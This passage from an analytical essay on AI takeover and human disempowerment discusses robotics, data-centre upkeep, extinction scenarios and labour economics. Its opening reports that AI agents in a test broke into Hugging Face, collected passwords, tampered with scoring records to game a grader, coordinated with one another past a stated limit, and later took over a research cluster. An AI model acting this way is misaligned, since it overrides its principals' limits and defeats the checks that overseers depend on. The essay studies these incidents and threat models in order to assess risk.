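The incident also shows that an agent can understand a limit without respecting it. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorized harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. OpenAI reports that by then some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group, much as Omohundro and Bostrom would expect. At least a fifth of the agents whose records METR studied showed interest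 in tampering with those records, and about 7% succeeded on a small scale. When they gave a reason, it was to trick the automatic scorer, and METR found no case in which an agent wrote about deceiving humans this way.

Nobody had programmed these habits in. According to OpenAI, complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and the training then reinforced it. OpenAI's engineers had accidentally produced something like the drives that LeCun rightly said engineers have no reason to build into a machine.

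The evidence has limits. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them. An agent's written reasoning may also differ from what caused its behaviour.

### Ambition or an unfinished task

In METR's account, the agents were trying to pass a test, and they attacked Hugging Face because the company might hold clues about the marking. METR describes no wish to rule among their motives. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended and the attack had produced little that would help them trick the scorer. An agent with a lasting ambition might have used its last hours to arrange to be run again.

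Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks in order to gain information for the others, and agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers who had little working time left. A survival instinct would not produce this behavior. It fits the idea that staying in operation is an instrumental goal, worth only as much as it contributes to the result. It fits less well with an agent that single-mindedly pursues its own assignment, because these agents had adopted goals from one another.

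However, the investigation was not designed to find out whether the agents had deeper goals. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, as well as the week after 13 July, when agents turned back to OpenAI's internal network and gained full control of a research cluster. The incident is therefore good evidence that agents can pursue a task far beyond its limits, but it provides almost no evidence about what they would do with power.

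OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. It also tried to teach its models to stay within limits. In August it was developing training tasks in which a model must keep to its original assignment even if it finds exposed passwords or meets persuasive peers. Other changes reward a model for recognising that a task is broken and then asking for clarification or stopping. A model could need this training even if it never sought power for its own sake.

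The tasks people give a machine determine how reassuring its lack of ambition is. The agents in July had a reason to cheat only until their test ended. A machine told to keep an electricity grid secure indefinitely has a lasting reason to prevent interference, though it may have no more desire to rule than those agents had.

### Restraint without fear or shame

But the absence of a body could also make a capable machine less restrained than a person. Fear of injury or prison stops many people from committing crimes, and guilt or pity stops others. A machine that can't suffer has no reason of its own to fear punishment, and one that feels no pity won't hesitate when it sees a victim.

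But a machine without feelings would also lack many of the motives for cruelty. It would not kill out of jealousy or start a war over an insult. People with a full set of social emotions have carried out massacres, sometimes out of loyalty to their friends. Whether a machine without emotions is more dangerous than a person therefore depends on which motives and restraints its training gives it instead. Some writers hope that intelligence itself would restrain it, because people became less violent as their societies became more educated. Yampolskiy replies, citing the orthogonality thesis, that a trend among humans, who start with human feelings, need not extend to other minds.

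The July agents provide some evidence for both inferences. METR estimates that over 90% of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined the attack. Agents that don't mind failing are easy to recruit, an advantage few human conspiracies have. But some agents refused. OpenAI quotes one that called the break-in "clearly unethical" and added "We won't." Others vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset under conditions they considered manipulative, and a few took steps to stop the transfer of private data. If these agents felt nothing, restraint does not require feeling, though it was much less common than joining in.

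The instructions and software that surround a model can also restrain it. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model would try to break into infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. With the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers normally get, that rate could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had left those protections out of the July tests to find out what the models could do.

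## Whether software could act in the physical world and keep itself running

The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted only through computers, which people kept running. Technicians replaced failed parts and utilities supplied power without the agents having to persuade them. A machine that displaced humanity could not count on this help. Premise 4 of the sufficiency argument, that a machine can get whatever else it needs from people or other machines, covers three different needs.

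The machine must cause physical effects, such as getting a parcel delivered or a valve closed. It must learn from physical experiments, because nobody has written down how every material, body or engine will behave. And if people stop working for it, it must keep its own hardware running. The first ability doesn't provide the other two. Anyone with a credit card can get a parcel delivered, but they can't learn from that whether a new alloy will crack, and they still depend on couriers.

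### Borrowed hands

The simplest objection to the sufficiency argument is that software has no body, so it can do little to people except through a screen. Yudkowsky and Soares answer this in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an AI could pay, blackmail or trick people, or simply ask for their help, and that with internet access it could do whatever a remote worker can. They compare such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison.

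The most ordinary way for software to act in the physical world would be to pay people. Workers already do physical jobs for clients they have never met, and a carpenter can build a crate without knowing what will go in it. Software could therefore divide a project among workers who each see only a harmless part. This becomes harder as the project grows, because large purchases involve banks, inspectors and suppliers who want to know who their customers are.

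Yudkowsky and Soares give two real examples of software persuading people. When OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, many users demanded it back, although the model had not been trying to recruit supporters. Another language model's output led hundreds of people to go to a Halloween parade that did not exist. Software can evidently get people to act, but these people, like the participants in the persuasion experiments, risked very little.

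The comparison with crime bosses has a similar weakness. People obey a boss in prison because they expect the associates he had before his arrest to punish disobedience. A new machine has no such associates, though it could build a reputation for paying well and on time.

Computers control many pumps, locks, cranes and machine tools, so software that controlled those computers could operate the equipment without having to persuade anyone. But most of this equipment does only one kind of job. A port crane can lift a container but can't open it and repair what is inside, and the port's staff can usually cut the crane's power. Robots could do more varied work. Yudkowsky and Soares think that software limits today's robots more than hardware does, and that companies may put AIs in charge of whole fleets of them without being tricked into it.

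These routes show that a machine without a body can cause physical effects, since generals and company directors also act through other people. Premise C of the missing-capacity argument, that the machine itself must have the missing capacity, is therefore false for this need. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and suggest that a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. Whether that would be enough depends on how much the assistants could do with the machine's advice.

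### Good advice and unpractised hands

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much such advice helps a beginner. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

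The only laboratory training either group received was in safety. Participants were given goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure of success was whether they completed three tasks: growing cells, assembling a piece of DNA and producing a laboratory virus.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically clearer, at 79.7% and 62.5%. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. The AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked across the tasks.

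With only nine complete successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit on its main measure. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks, which also included measuring RNA and small volumes of liquid. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI lowering the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubling it, though a modest benefit is most likely.

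Some participants may have failed because they correctly followed bad advice, since the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that watching someone else do the work helps. The trial had no group of experienced technicians or of novices with a teacher, so it can't measure how much practice helps. Still, 144 of the 153 participants never completed the three core tasks, so plentiful written advice did not turn most beginners into competent technicians within eight weeks.

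All the models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. The participants also had to decide what to ask, whereas a machine in charge of the work could watch through a camera and correct each error as it happened. It could also avoid the problem by hiring experienced technicians instead of novices like Hong and colleagues' participants, but technicians would be more likely to realise that something was wrong with the job.

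### Thinking faster than the experiments

Even with skilled helpers, a machine has to wait for the results of its experiments. The AI researcher François Chollet made a broad version of this point in a 2017 essay, which MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes passage by passage. Chollet argued that intelligence belongs to a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture, so improving the brain alone would achieve little, just as speeding up only the conveyor belt doesn't increase a factory's output. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He also noted that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world.

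Yudkowsky, replying for MIRI, accepts that any mind needs some experience of its surroundings but sees no reason why it should need much. He doubts it would matter if an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus's body, and cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and surpassed all human players within three days. He also argues that the limits of gifted people reveal little about very different minds, because gifted people's brains are nearly the same as everyone else's. Similarly, it would be wrong to infer that humans can't reach the Moon because the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets.

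The point about chimpanzees is a good answer to Chollet's argument from high IQs. AlphaGo Zero is a weaker example, because the rules of Go are short and complete, so a computer can play millions of games without acting in the physical world. No computer contains the complete rules for how a new drug will behave in a human liver, so somebody has to give the drug to a patient and wait for the result.

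Yudkowsky also makes a guess that helps to show what the disagreement is about. He imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but can't run new experiments in physics or biology, and still use ordinary computers. Progress in AI, he suggests, might then be 50 times faster rather than 1,000. Let *s* be the share of the original working time that faster thinking can't shorten. If the remaining work goes 1,000 times faster, the overall speed-up is

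1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/1000).

For this to equal 50, *s* must be about 2%. If *s* were 10%, the whole project would go only about 10 times faster, and if it were 50%, not quite twice as fast. A very fast mind therefore speeds up work that is almost all thinking far more than work that is half waiting. The formula underestimates the speedup if a cleverer researcher needs fewer experiments or can run many at once, though running many at once takes more laboratories and more hands.

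The journalist Timothy Lee makes the same point against Yudkowsky and Soares in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. Their best guess is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and could then design new forms of life. But they also argue that evolution is too complex for anyone to predict its results, however clever they are, and that for much the same reason developers can't control the AI systems they grow. Lee sees a tension between these claims, because if no level of intelligence can predict some systems, living things are probably among them, and a machine would have to learn what its designs do by slow trial and error.

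This objection is strong against the one-week timeline but weaker against the wider claim, because people often get what they want from systems they can't fully predict. Farmers bred modern maize without understanding genes, by planting many variants and keeping the best. But this took a great many growing seasons, which supports Lee's view of the pace.

Simulation might replace some of the waiting. In an online discussion at Understanding AI, one participant argued that a million fast AIs could soon design a rocket, but somebody would still have to build and test it. Every simulation simplifies, and only a physical test can show whether it left out something important. A supplier might also deliver a part that doesn't match its specification. Another participant replied that engineers can build a sound skyscraper without first building several that collapse.

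Engineers can build a skyscraper that stands on the first attempt because steel and concrete have been tested for well over a century, and a machine would have the records of those tests. It would therefore need few experiments if it used familiar technology, but many if its plan relied on something new. Lee's objection is a strong one against scenarios with custom-built organisms, but much weaker against a takeover that uses banks, telephones and existing weapons, which already work.

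Lee's separate objection, which also applies to those plans, is that governments and large companies own nearly everything a rogue AI would need and would resist losing it. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped the United States build the atomic bomb, but Roosevelt and Truman, who knew far less physics, stayed in charge because building it took resources that only a government could mobilise. Lee adds that people could ask other AI models for help, so a rogue machine would have to beat people advised by the second-best AI.

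The physicists were not trying to seize power, so their case shows only that intelligence doesn't bring power automatically. Help from other AIs also depends on their loyalty, and the July agents were quick to help one another. Still, a small lead in intelligence would hardly make up for starting with no money, land or army. But if governments and companies willingly hand control to machines, the machines get those resources too.

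### Robots in late 2026

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers play draughts or do well on intelligence tests, as adults can, than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. He explained that natural selection had refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. Picking up a cup feels effortless because the difficult part happens unconsciously, which is also why nobody can write down instructions for doing it.

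The paradox describes how AI happened to develop, so it could stop being true. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a laboratory for robot safety, say robotics is improving but still has trouble with anything unfamiliar. Models trained on large, varied sets of robot data fail at handling tasks that are new to them. They also do worse when the objects, instructions or surroundings change, and developers still have to adapt them to each task and robot body.

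One recent model, π0.5, does considerably better and can work in kitchens and bedrooms it was not trained in. Its training mixture helps explain this, since according to Alt and colleagues, 97.6% of the examples came from sources such as other robots, web images and hand-written labels for parts of tasks. If robots can learn this much from one another and from pictures, the shortage of physical experience may be easier to overcome than Moravec's paradox suggests.

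Self-driving vehicles are further along and already in wide use, but driving mainly requires avoiding contact with objects, which robots that cook, clean or repair must handle constantly. Most robots that handle objects in factories and homes currently need safety fences or similar equipment to separate them from people. Factories have millions of robots, but most repeat a fixed set of movements, so their number is weak evidence of how well robots could replace human workers.

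A robot that looks impressive in a kitchen may still be too unreliable to maintain a building. If a repair takes 20 steps and the robot gets each one right 95% of the time, it will complete the repair without an error in only about 36% of attempts (0.95²⁰). At 99.9% per step, it will do so in about 98%. A robot can often try again after a mistake, but not if it has snapped a connector or dropped the replacement part.

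The time between human interventions is a better measure of independence than success on a single task. If 100,000 working robots each needed a person's help for 15 minutes after every eight hours of work, an average of about 3,100 people would be helping them at any moment. If each robot needed that help only once in 720 hours, about 35 people would be enough. A government or a large company could easily employ either number. But for machines to operate without people, the number would have to fall to zero, and the last few problems are likely to be strange ones that no robot has been trained to handle.

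### A data centre that nobody repairs

Keeping a machine running involves a great deal of this kind of work, because its hardware wears out. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 AI chips and 10% of them fail each year. It loses about 27 chips a day at first, and technicians normally replace them. If everyone stopped coming to work but the power stayed on, the share of chips still working after *t* years would be 0.9ᵗ. Half would be left when

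*t* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6 years.

This assumes that every surviving chip remains useful. Data centres often group chips in servers, and a fault in one chip can disable the whole server. If each group of eight works only when all eight chips do, half the groups will fail in an eighth of the time it takes half the chips to fail, or about ten months. The table gives the time to half capacity for three assumed failure rates.

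| Chips that fail each year | Every surviving chip remains useful | Groups of eight need every chip |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 10 months |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 5 months |

How long a data centre would stay useful depends heavily on both the assumed failure rate and the design. It would last far longer if its software could work around broken chips, or if most of the chips were kept switched off as spares and the machine could manage with less computing power. But a constant failure rate underestimates failures in old equipment, which tends to break down more often as it ages.

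Failures in parts other than the chips are a more serious problem. A blocked strainer in the cooling system could force thousands of healthy chips to shut down until someone cleaned it. A loss of mains electricity would stop everything at once unless the site had its own supply, and backup generators need fuel that somebody has to deliver.

A stock of spare parts would postpone the problem if robots could install them. Once the stock ran out, each new part would have to come from a factory with needs of its own.

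| Part | What a replacement requires |
|---|---|
| AI chip | Purified silicon, very pure water, special gases, memory chips and a factory with precise optical machinery |
| Power supply | Capacitors, copper windings and other electronic components |
| Cooling pump | Cast metal, bearings, seals and an electric motor |
| Network link | Glass fibre, small lasers and connectors |
| Transformer | Special steel, copper, insulating oil and heavy transport |

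Each entry depends on more factories, mines, roads and power stations, and people run nearly all of them. Copies of a machine in several countries would protect it against a fire in one building, but they would all depend on the same industries. A machine that lost its human workers today would therefore eventually stop working, probably because its electricity supply failed long before half its chips had worn out.

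### What it would take to kill everyone

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, concluded in 2025 that it would be very hard for AI to cause human extinction, partly because of the upkeep it would need. The lead researcher, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it with scenarios involving nuclear war, disease and climate change.

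Nuclear war came closest to confirming the hypothesis. The world's 12,000 or so warheads could cause a catastrophe, but people live in too many places for the explosions, fallout and cold to kill them all. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. The team still judged it plausible that engineered diseases could cause extinction if something also killed the communities that isolated themselves. Industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide might also make the whole planet uninhabitable. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely difficult to achieve but not impossible.

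The team found that an AI would need four things:

- an objective that leads it to cause extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing for long enough;
- the ability to carry on without people to support it.

Vermeer includes the last because the collapse of society would not kill everyone. The AI would still have to deal with the survivors when nobody was repairing power lines or delivering spare parts. It would need human helpers early in the plan but would have to manage without them later, so even a very persuasive machine could fail.

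The requirement that a machine have human deaths as its objective is less convincing. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to die as a side effect of what a machine does for other reasons. Vermeer would reply that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, but a machine could deliberately carry out an enormous industrial project without aiming to kill anyone.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a response from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that the RAND team used the wrong threshold, because conquerors rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's nine million inhabitants. An AI might likewise take control with relatively little violence, and the group argues that it could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

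The first half of this argument is sound, and it gives a good reason not to treat the difficulty of extinction as evidence against disempowerment. The Dutch example needs some care, because Germany had an army on Dutch soil and could occupy the country afterwards with the help of many Dutch officials who stayed in their jobs. A machine would need some equivalent of those soldiers and officials. The second half of the argument assumes that the machine lasts. It has unlimited time only if people keep replacing its chips and pumps or robots learn to do so.

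### Robots that build robots

If robots could mine ore, run factories and repair one another, a machine would no longer need human workers. Alt and colleagues describe an extreme case in which robots build and maintain other robots, including copies of themselves. The result would be an "industrial explosion", a physical counterpart to Good's intelligence explosion.

In *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates how fast such an economy could grow. It starts with input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. A steel mill, for example, uses coal, machinery and electricity, and making the machinery uses steel. Forethought uses these tables to calculate how long an economy would take to produce a second copy of itself if labour cost nothing, and gets roughly a year, even with conservative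 assumptions and heavy regulation. It also argues that shortages of raw materials would not stop the growth, and that competition would make it hard for any country to hold back.

At that rate, 100,000 robots would become about 100 million in ten years. But the estimate assumes labour is already free, so it can't show whether or when robots will be able to do all the work. If robots could make everything except one type of bearing, the economy would grow only as fast as people supplied that bearing. The factories that make advanced chips may be among the last to need people, and robots need chips.

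Robots could get past this stage gradually, with people's help. Companies have good commercial reasons to automate one job after another, and each new robot would learn partly from the data of earlier ones, as π0.5 did. This could happen without anyone intending to make machines independent of people. A government that wanted to keep machines dependent on people could watch for when robots can repair robots, chip factories and power stations without human help, because that matters more than the number of robots.

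### Power over workers and survival without them

Machines could disempower people long before they could run without human labor. Rulers have always depended on farmers, builders and soldiers, and a machine in charge of a country could depend on electricians in the same way. It could pay them as any employer does. Most would have no reason to refuse, especially if their wages, food deliveries and heating relied on the computers they were repairing.

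But those electricians could also stop work. If enough of them did so together, the machine would eventually fail, however good it was at chess or argument. This is a real obstacle to *permanent* disempowerment, because people who can still shut down whatever rules them could regain power. Shutting it down would hurt people if hospitals and water supplies had come to depend on it, and strikers would need a way to organise that the machine did not control.

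Automation would weaken this protection. Alt and colleagues warn that when machines take over physical work, people lose the practical knowledge they would need to do it again, and buildings and streets come to suit machines instead of people. They add that military robots would remove one of the last checks on a coup, the need for soldiers to support it. The change could come gradually, without any disaster. Premise 4 is therefore already plausible for temporary control, since a machine could borrow most of what it lacked. For permanent control, its plausibility depends on how much more of their own work people automate.

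Extinction would require much more. If a machine killed the people who maintain it before robots could replace them, it would destroy itself too, and any survivors would only have to outlast it. Premise 4 fails for extinction at present because other machines couldn't supply what the machine needed once everyone was dead. Until they could, a machine with long-term goals would have a strong reason to keep people alive and working.

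A machine without long-term goals would not have that reason. The library's machine in the earlier example needed ten hours to index its letters, and would lose nothing if its chips failed a year later. A machine could also misjudge how long it would last, as the July agents misjudged how OpenAI would mark their test. In either case, dependence on human upkeep would not stop the machine from starting something terrible, though it might break down before finishing.

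## Whether abilities that only humans have would keep humans in charge

If a machine needed electricians to repair it, they could stop it by refusing, which would give them power over it. People might keep that kind of power indefinitely if some human work always remains irreplaceable. Machines might never match people at some embodied, social or creative work, such as nursing, live comedy or choosing which scientific questions to pursue, and they might never try to seize power. Even then, humanity could lose its deciding role through the second branch of premise 5, in which people hand over control. Irreplaceable work would prevent this only if being needed is enough to keep people in charge.

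### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no machine plans a takeover. In their account, states, firms and culture serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people. A government funded by taxes has to let people prosper enough to pay them, and one that relies on an army has to keep its soldiers loyal. A firm has to offer conditions that its workers will accept. A custom that ruined everyone who followed it would soon die out.

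Kulveit and colleagues call this second influence implicit alignment, because it pushes institutions towards human interests without anyone designing it to. It weakens if machines can do people's work. A government could then tax a few data centres instead of millions of wages, and guard itself with robots. People might go on voting, but officials would face fewer consequences for ignoring them. Competition would make this shift hard to stop, since a firm that kept slower human managers would lose customers to one that didn't. As people lost influence in one area, they would also lose it faster in others. Companies with no workers to pay could spend more on lobbying, for instance, and articles and films made by machines could persuade people that handing over more decisions was sensible.

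Human disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer even as they lose influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet their basic needs.

Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. In Qatar, for example, foreigners who cannot vote do nearly all the work, while citizens live well on gas revenue but have little power over the emir. Norway, the standard counterexample, became rich from oil and stayed a democracy, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and still relies on its citizens' work and taxes. The two cases suggest that a state that needs its people less is under less pressure to serve them, but that good institutions can withstand this if they are already in place.

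In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, calls liberal democracy a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. If he is right, democracy could lose one of its supports, the state's need for such citizens. People may now defend it for other reasons, though, such as habit and belief.

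People could lose influence even if they remain part of every decision. A doctor, for example, might still be needed for her manner with patients while software chose every treatment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If these teams outperform people working without AI, but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want.

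### What scarce human work would earn

Economists often use one formula to describe how two kinds of work combine. Let *Y* be total output, *A* the amount of machine work and *H* the amount of work that only humans can do. Then

Y = [aA^r + (1 − a)H^r]^(1/r).

The number *a* sets the weight of machine work, and *r* sets how easily one kind of work can replace the other. At *r* = 1 they are fully interchangeable, and the lower *r* is, the harder it is to substitute one for the other. Let *a* = 0.5 and *H* = 1. If employers pay for each kind of work according to what a little more of it would add to output, the share of income that goes to human work is

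H^r / (A^r + H^r) = 1 / (A^r + 1).

When *A* = 1, this is 50% for any value of *r*.

Now suppose machine work grows a hundredfold. In the first case, the two kinds of work are hard to substitute for each other (*r* = −1), as in a hospital where machines make diagnoses and only nurses can care for the patients. More diagnoses are little use without more nurses, so another nurse adds far more than another machine, and nearly all the money goes to the nurses. Since 100^(−1) is 0.01, the human share is 1/1.01, or about 99%. But total output only roughly doubles, and no number of machines could more than double it.

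If machines can easily stand in for people, with *r* = 0.5, the human share falls instead. The square root of 100 is 10, so the share is 1/11, or about 9%. Output rises about thirtyfold because a shortage of human work no longer limits it.

The third case goes back to *r* = −1 and *A* = 100, but now robots can do nursing too. They don't have to equal the best nurses, as long as their work counts towards *H*. Suppose *H* grows from 1 to 10 and robots supply nine tenths of it. Nursing still earns 0.1/(0.01 + 0.1), or about 91% of income, but people do only a tenth of the nursing, so they earn about 9% of total income.

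| Case | Total output | Share earned by human work | Amount earned by human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: *A* = 1, *H* = 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| *A* = 100, hard to substitute | 1.98 | 99% | 1.96 |
| *A* = 100, easy to substitute | 30.25 | 9% | 2.75 |
| *A* = 100, hard to substitute, robots do nine tenths of *H* | 18.2 | 9% | 1.65 |

People can earn more from 9% of a huge output than from 99% of a small one, so a falling share doesn't have to make them poor. It does more to reduce their influence. Someone whose income rises fivefold while everyone else's rises fiftyfold can buy more bread, but will be outbid for land more often and will have less to spend on a political campaign than their rivals.

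When the robots arrive, the nurses' share of income falls from 99% to 9%, even though they are as skilled as before. Income that depends on a skill being irreplaceable is therefore fragile. The 99% share also gives companies a reason to try to automate nursing, since whoever succeeded would collect most of it.

### An economy that would not miss its workers

In *We Won’t be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a similar result with a more general argument. He assumes that a finite amount of computing power can reproduce any human work, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He calls a type of work a bottleneck if output can grow indefinitely only if people or machines do ever more of that work or its price rises without limit. All other work is supplementary. His examples of likely bottlenecks include producing energy, making decisions and policing, while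 crafts, hospitality and judicial work may be supplementary.

Restrepo proves that machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. A growing economy needs more and more of this work, but people can supply only a fixed amount, so its price rises until computers can do it more cheaply. This applies beyond the hospital, because pay for human work keeps rising as *A* grows even at *r* = 0.5. That work is therefore also a bottleneck by his definition, and companies would eventually have a reason to automate it.

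Once a computer can do a person's work, nobody would pay the person more than the computer costs to run. If £40 of computing power could replace an hour of a nurse's work, no nurse could earn more than £40 an hour. Wages wouldn't fall to zero, because computing power is never free. In Restrepo's model, workers as a group earn more than they did before AI, because otherwise they could do better by setting up a separate economy without AI. This argument can fail if that separate economy would have to compete with the AI economy for something scarce, such as land.

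Wages nevertheless become a vanishing share of the economy. Restrepo shows that they can't exceed the share of all computing power, brains included, that human work is worth. He cites estimates that a brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers can currently perform about 10²¹. Ten billion brains would then be worth at most 10²⁸. If computers reached 10³⁰, the labour share could be no more than about

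10²⁸ / (10³⁰ + 10²⁸) ≈ 1%.

Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, whereas in a world with such AI "we would not be missed". In such a world, a strike like the electricians' would achieve nothing. (Restrepo discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.)

Supporters of the missing-capacity argument deny Restrepo's premise that enough computing power could reproduce all essential work. If they are right, his proof would not apply, and the economy would stay in the second row of the table, with slow growth and well-paid people. Restrepo also considers the objection that patients want a human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that equals the best in the world, is available at any hour and never tires, and he doubts that many people would insist on a human one.

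In a published reply, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) give the better example of athletes, whom machines can't replace because audiences come to see human struggle. But they also point out that growth doesn't require machines to do everything, only enough kinds of work for output to keep rising. So athletes could keep their jobs forever in an economy that barely depended on them.

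If Restrepo has sorted these examples correctly, people might still serve drinks and perform concerts while machines made the decisions and policed the streets. Courts are an exception. The economy might grow without human judges, but judges decide other people's cases, so keeping them human would preserve more human control than keeping a thousand bar jobs.

### Bottlenecks so far

Software provides some of the best current evidence of a bottleneck. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (summarised by MIT Sloan in September 2026). Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and get it to customers. Similarly, in the formula with *r* = −1 and the same amount of human work, 2.8 times as much machine work raises output by only 47%.

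This is evidence that more code isn't enough to produce more finished products, but it doesn't show why. Much of the extra code may have had little value. The evidence also doesn't show that the slow steps need a human. Companies are trying to automate testing as well as coding, and if they succeed, releases could catch up. Downloads may be harder to increase, since users have limited time and may not want more software.

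Cost can also keep people in work that machines can do. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that, for tasks computer vision could already perform, employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also doubt that computing power will keep growing as Restrepo assumes, because microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year in 1994–2003 but by only 4% a year in 2015–2018. AI relies on other kinds of chips, which kept improving for longer, but Thompson and colleagues expect them to reach the same physical limits.

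Customers' preference for human workers is another obstacle to automation. Lee (2023) notes in *Why I'm not worried about AI causing mass unemployment* that Starbucks could already automate much of a barista's work, but its customers pay partly to have a person make their coffee. He expects the same preference to protect nurses, teachers and judges. He also notes that American banks installed hundreds of thousands of cash machines in the 1980s and 1990s, which made branches cheaper to run. Banks therefore opened more branches, and the number of tellers changed little between 1980 and 2010.

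The number of tellers has fallen since then, as customers moved to banking by phone. The cash machine had taken over one task, and branches still needed people for the rest, but phone banking removed much of the need for branches. The tellers' remaining skills had protected their jobs for about thirty years, and they came to matter less even though no machine had learned to match them. A machine might likewise make other human abilities unnecessary without acquiring them.

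Lee's argument is about jobs, and it may well be right about them for a long time. But holding those jobs wouldn't necessarily give people a say in major decisions. Millions of baristas could have steady work in a country where machines set interest rates and plan wars.

### Being needed without being in charge

Horses are the usual example of workers made redundant by machines. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960. Tractors and lorries replaced them because they were good enough at pulling things, which was what most owners paid for, even though they could not do everything a horse can, such as breed or find its way home.

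The comparison with horses is useful mainly for the period before tractors replaced them. In the autumn of 1872, an outbreak of horse flu stopped streetcars and deliveries in many American cities, which showed how much those cities needed horses. Yet horses had no control over the cities, because they couldn't withhold their work to get something in return. Being needed brought them food and stables, and when the need shrank, they had nothing else to protect them. Humans can organise and already hold legal rights, so the fate of horses is weak evidence about what would happen to people. It is still good evidence that being useful does not bring power by itself.

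Human workers have been in a similar position. For most of the twentieth century, South Africa's economy depended on gold mines, and the mines depended on black miners, but this gave the miners neither control nor good pay. They could not vote in national elections, the law kept them out of skilled jobs, and their real pay hardly rose from the 1910s to the 1960s. When tens of thousands of them struck in 1946, the police broke the strike within about a week. The formula would have predicted good wages for workers the mines needed so badly, but it assumes that employers compete for workers who are free to bargain, and the miners lacked the rights to do so.

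But the miners did eventually gain influence by withholding their work. Black trade unions won legal recognition in 1979, and around 300,000 miners joined a three-week strike in 1987. The strike failed to win the pay rise they wanted, but the labour movement was one of the pressures that led to the first election open to all adults, in 1994. Being needed gave the miners a means of winning power that unneeded workers would have lacked. It took them decades to use it because they first had to win the freedom to organise.

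### Votes, property and law

People can also have power when the economy doesn't need their work. Pensioners produce little for sale, but they vote in large numbers and often own homes and savings. Governments are reluctant to cut their pensions. If the economy no longer needed anyone's work, voting and property rights could in principle protect everyone.

Ownership matters because the income from machines goes to whoever owns them. The 9% in the table is the share earned by human work. If people owned all the machines, they would also receive the other 91%, as profits or rent. Restrepo suggests that governments could redistribute these gains through a universal income, or treat computing power as a public resource and share the returns. Thompson and colleagues warn that if only a few people owned the machines, their wealth could give them overwhelming political power.

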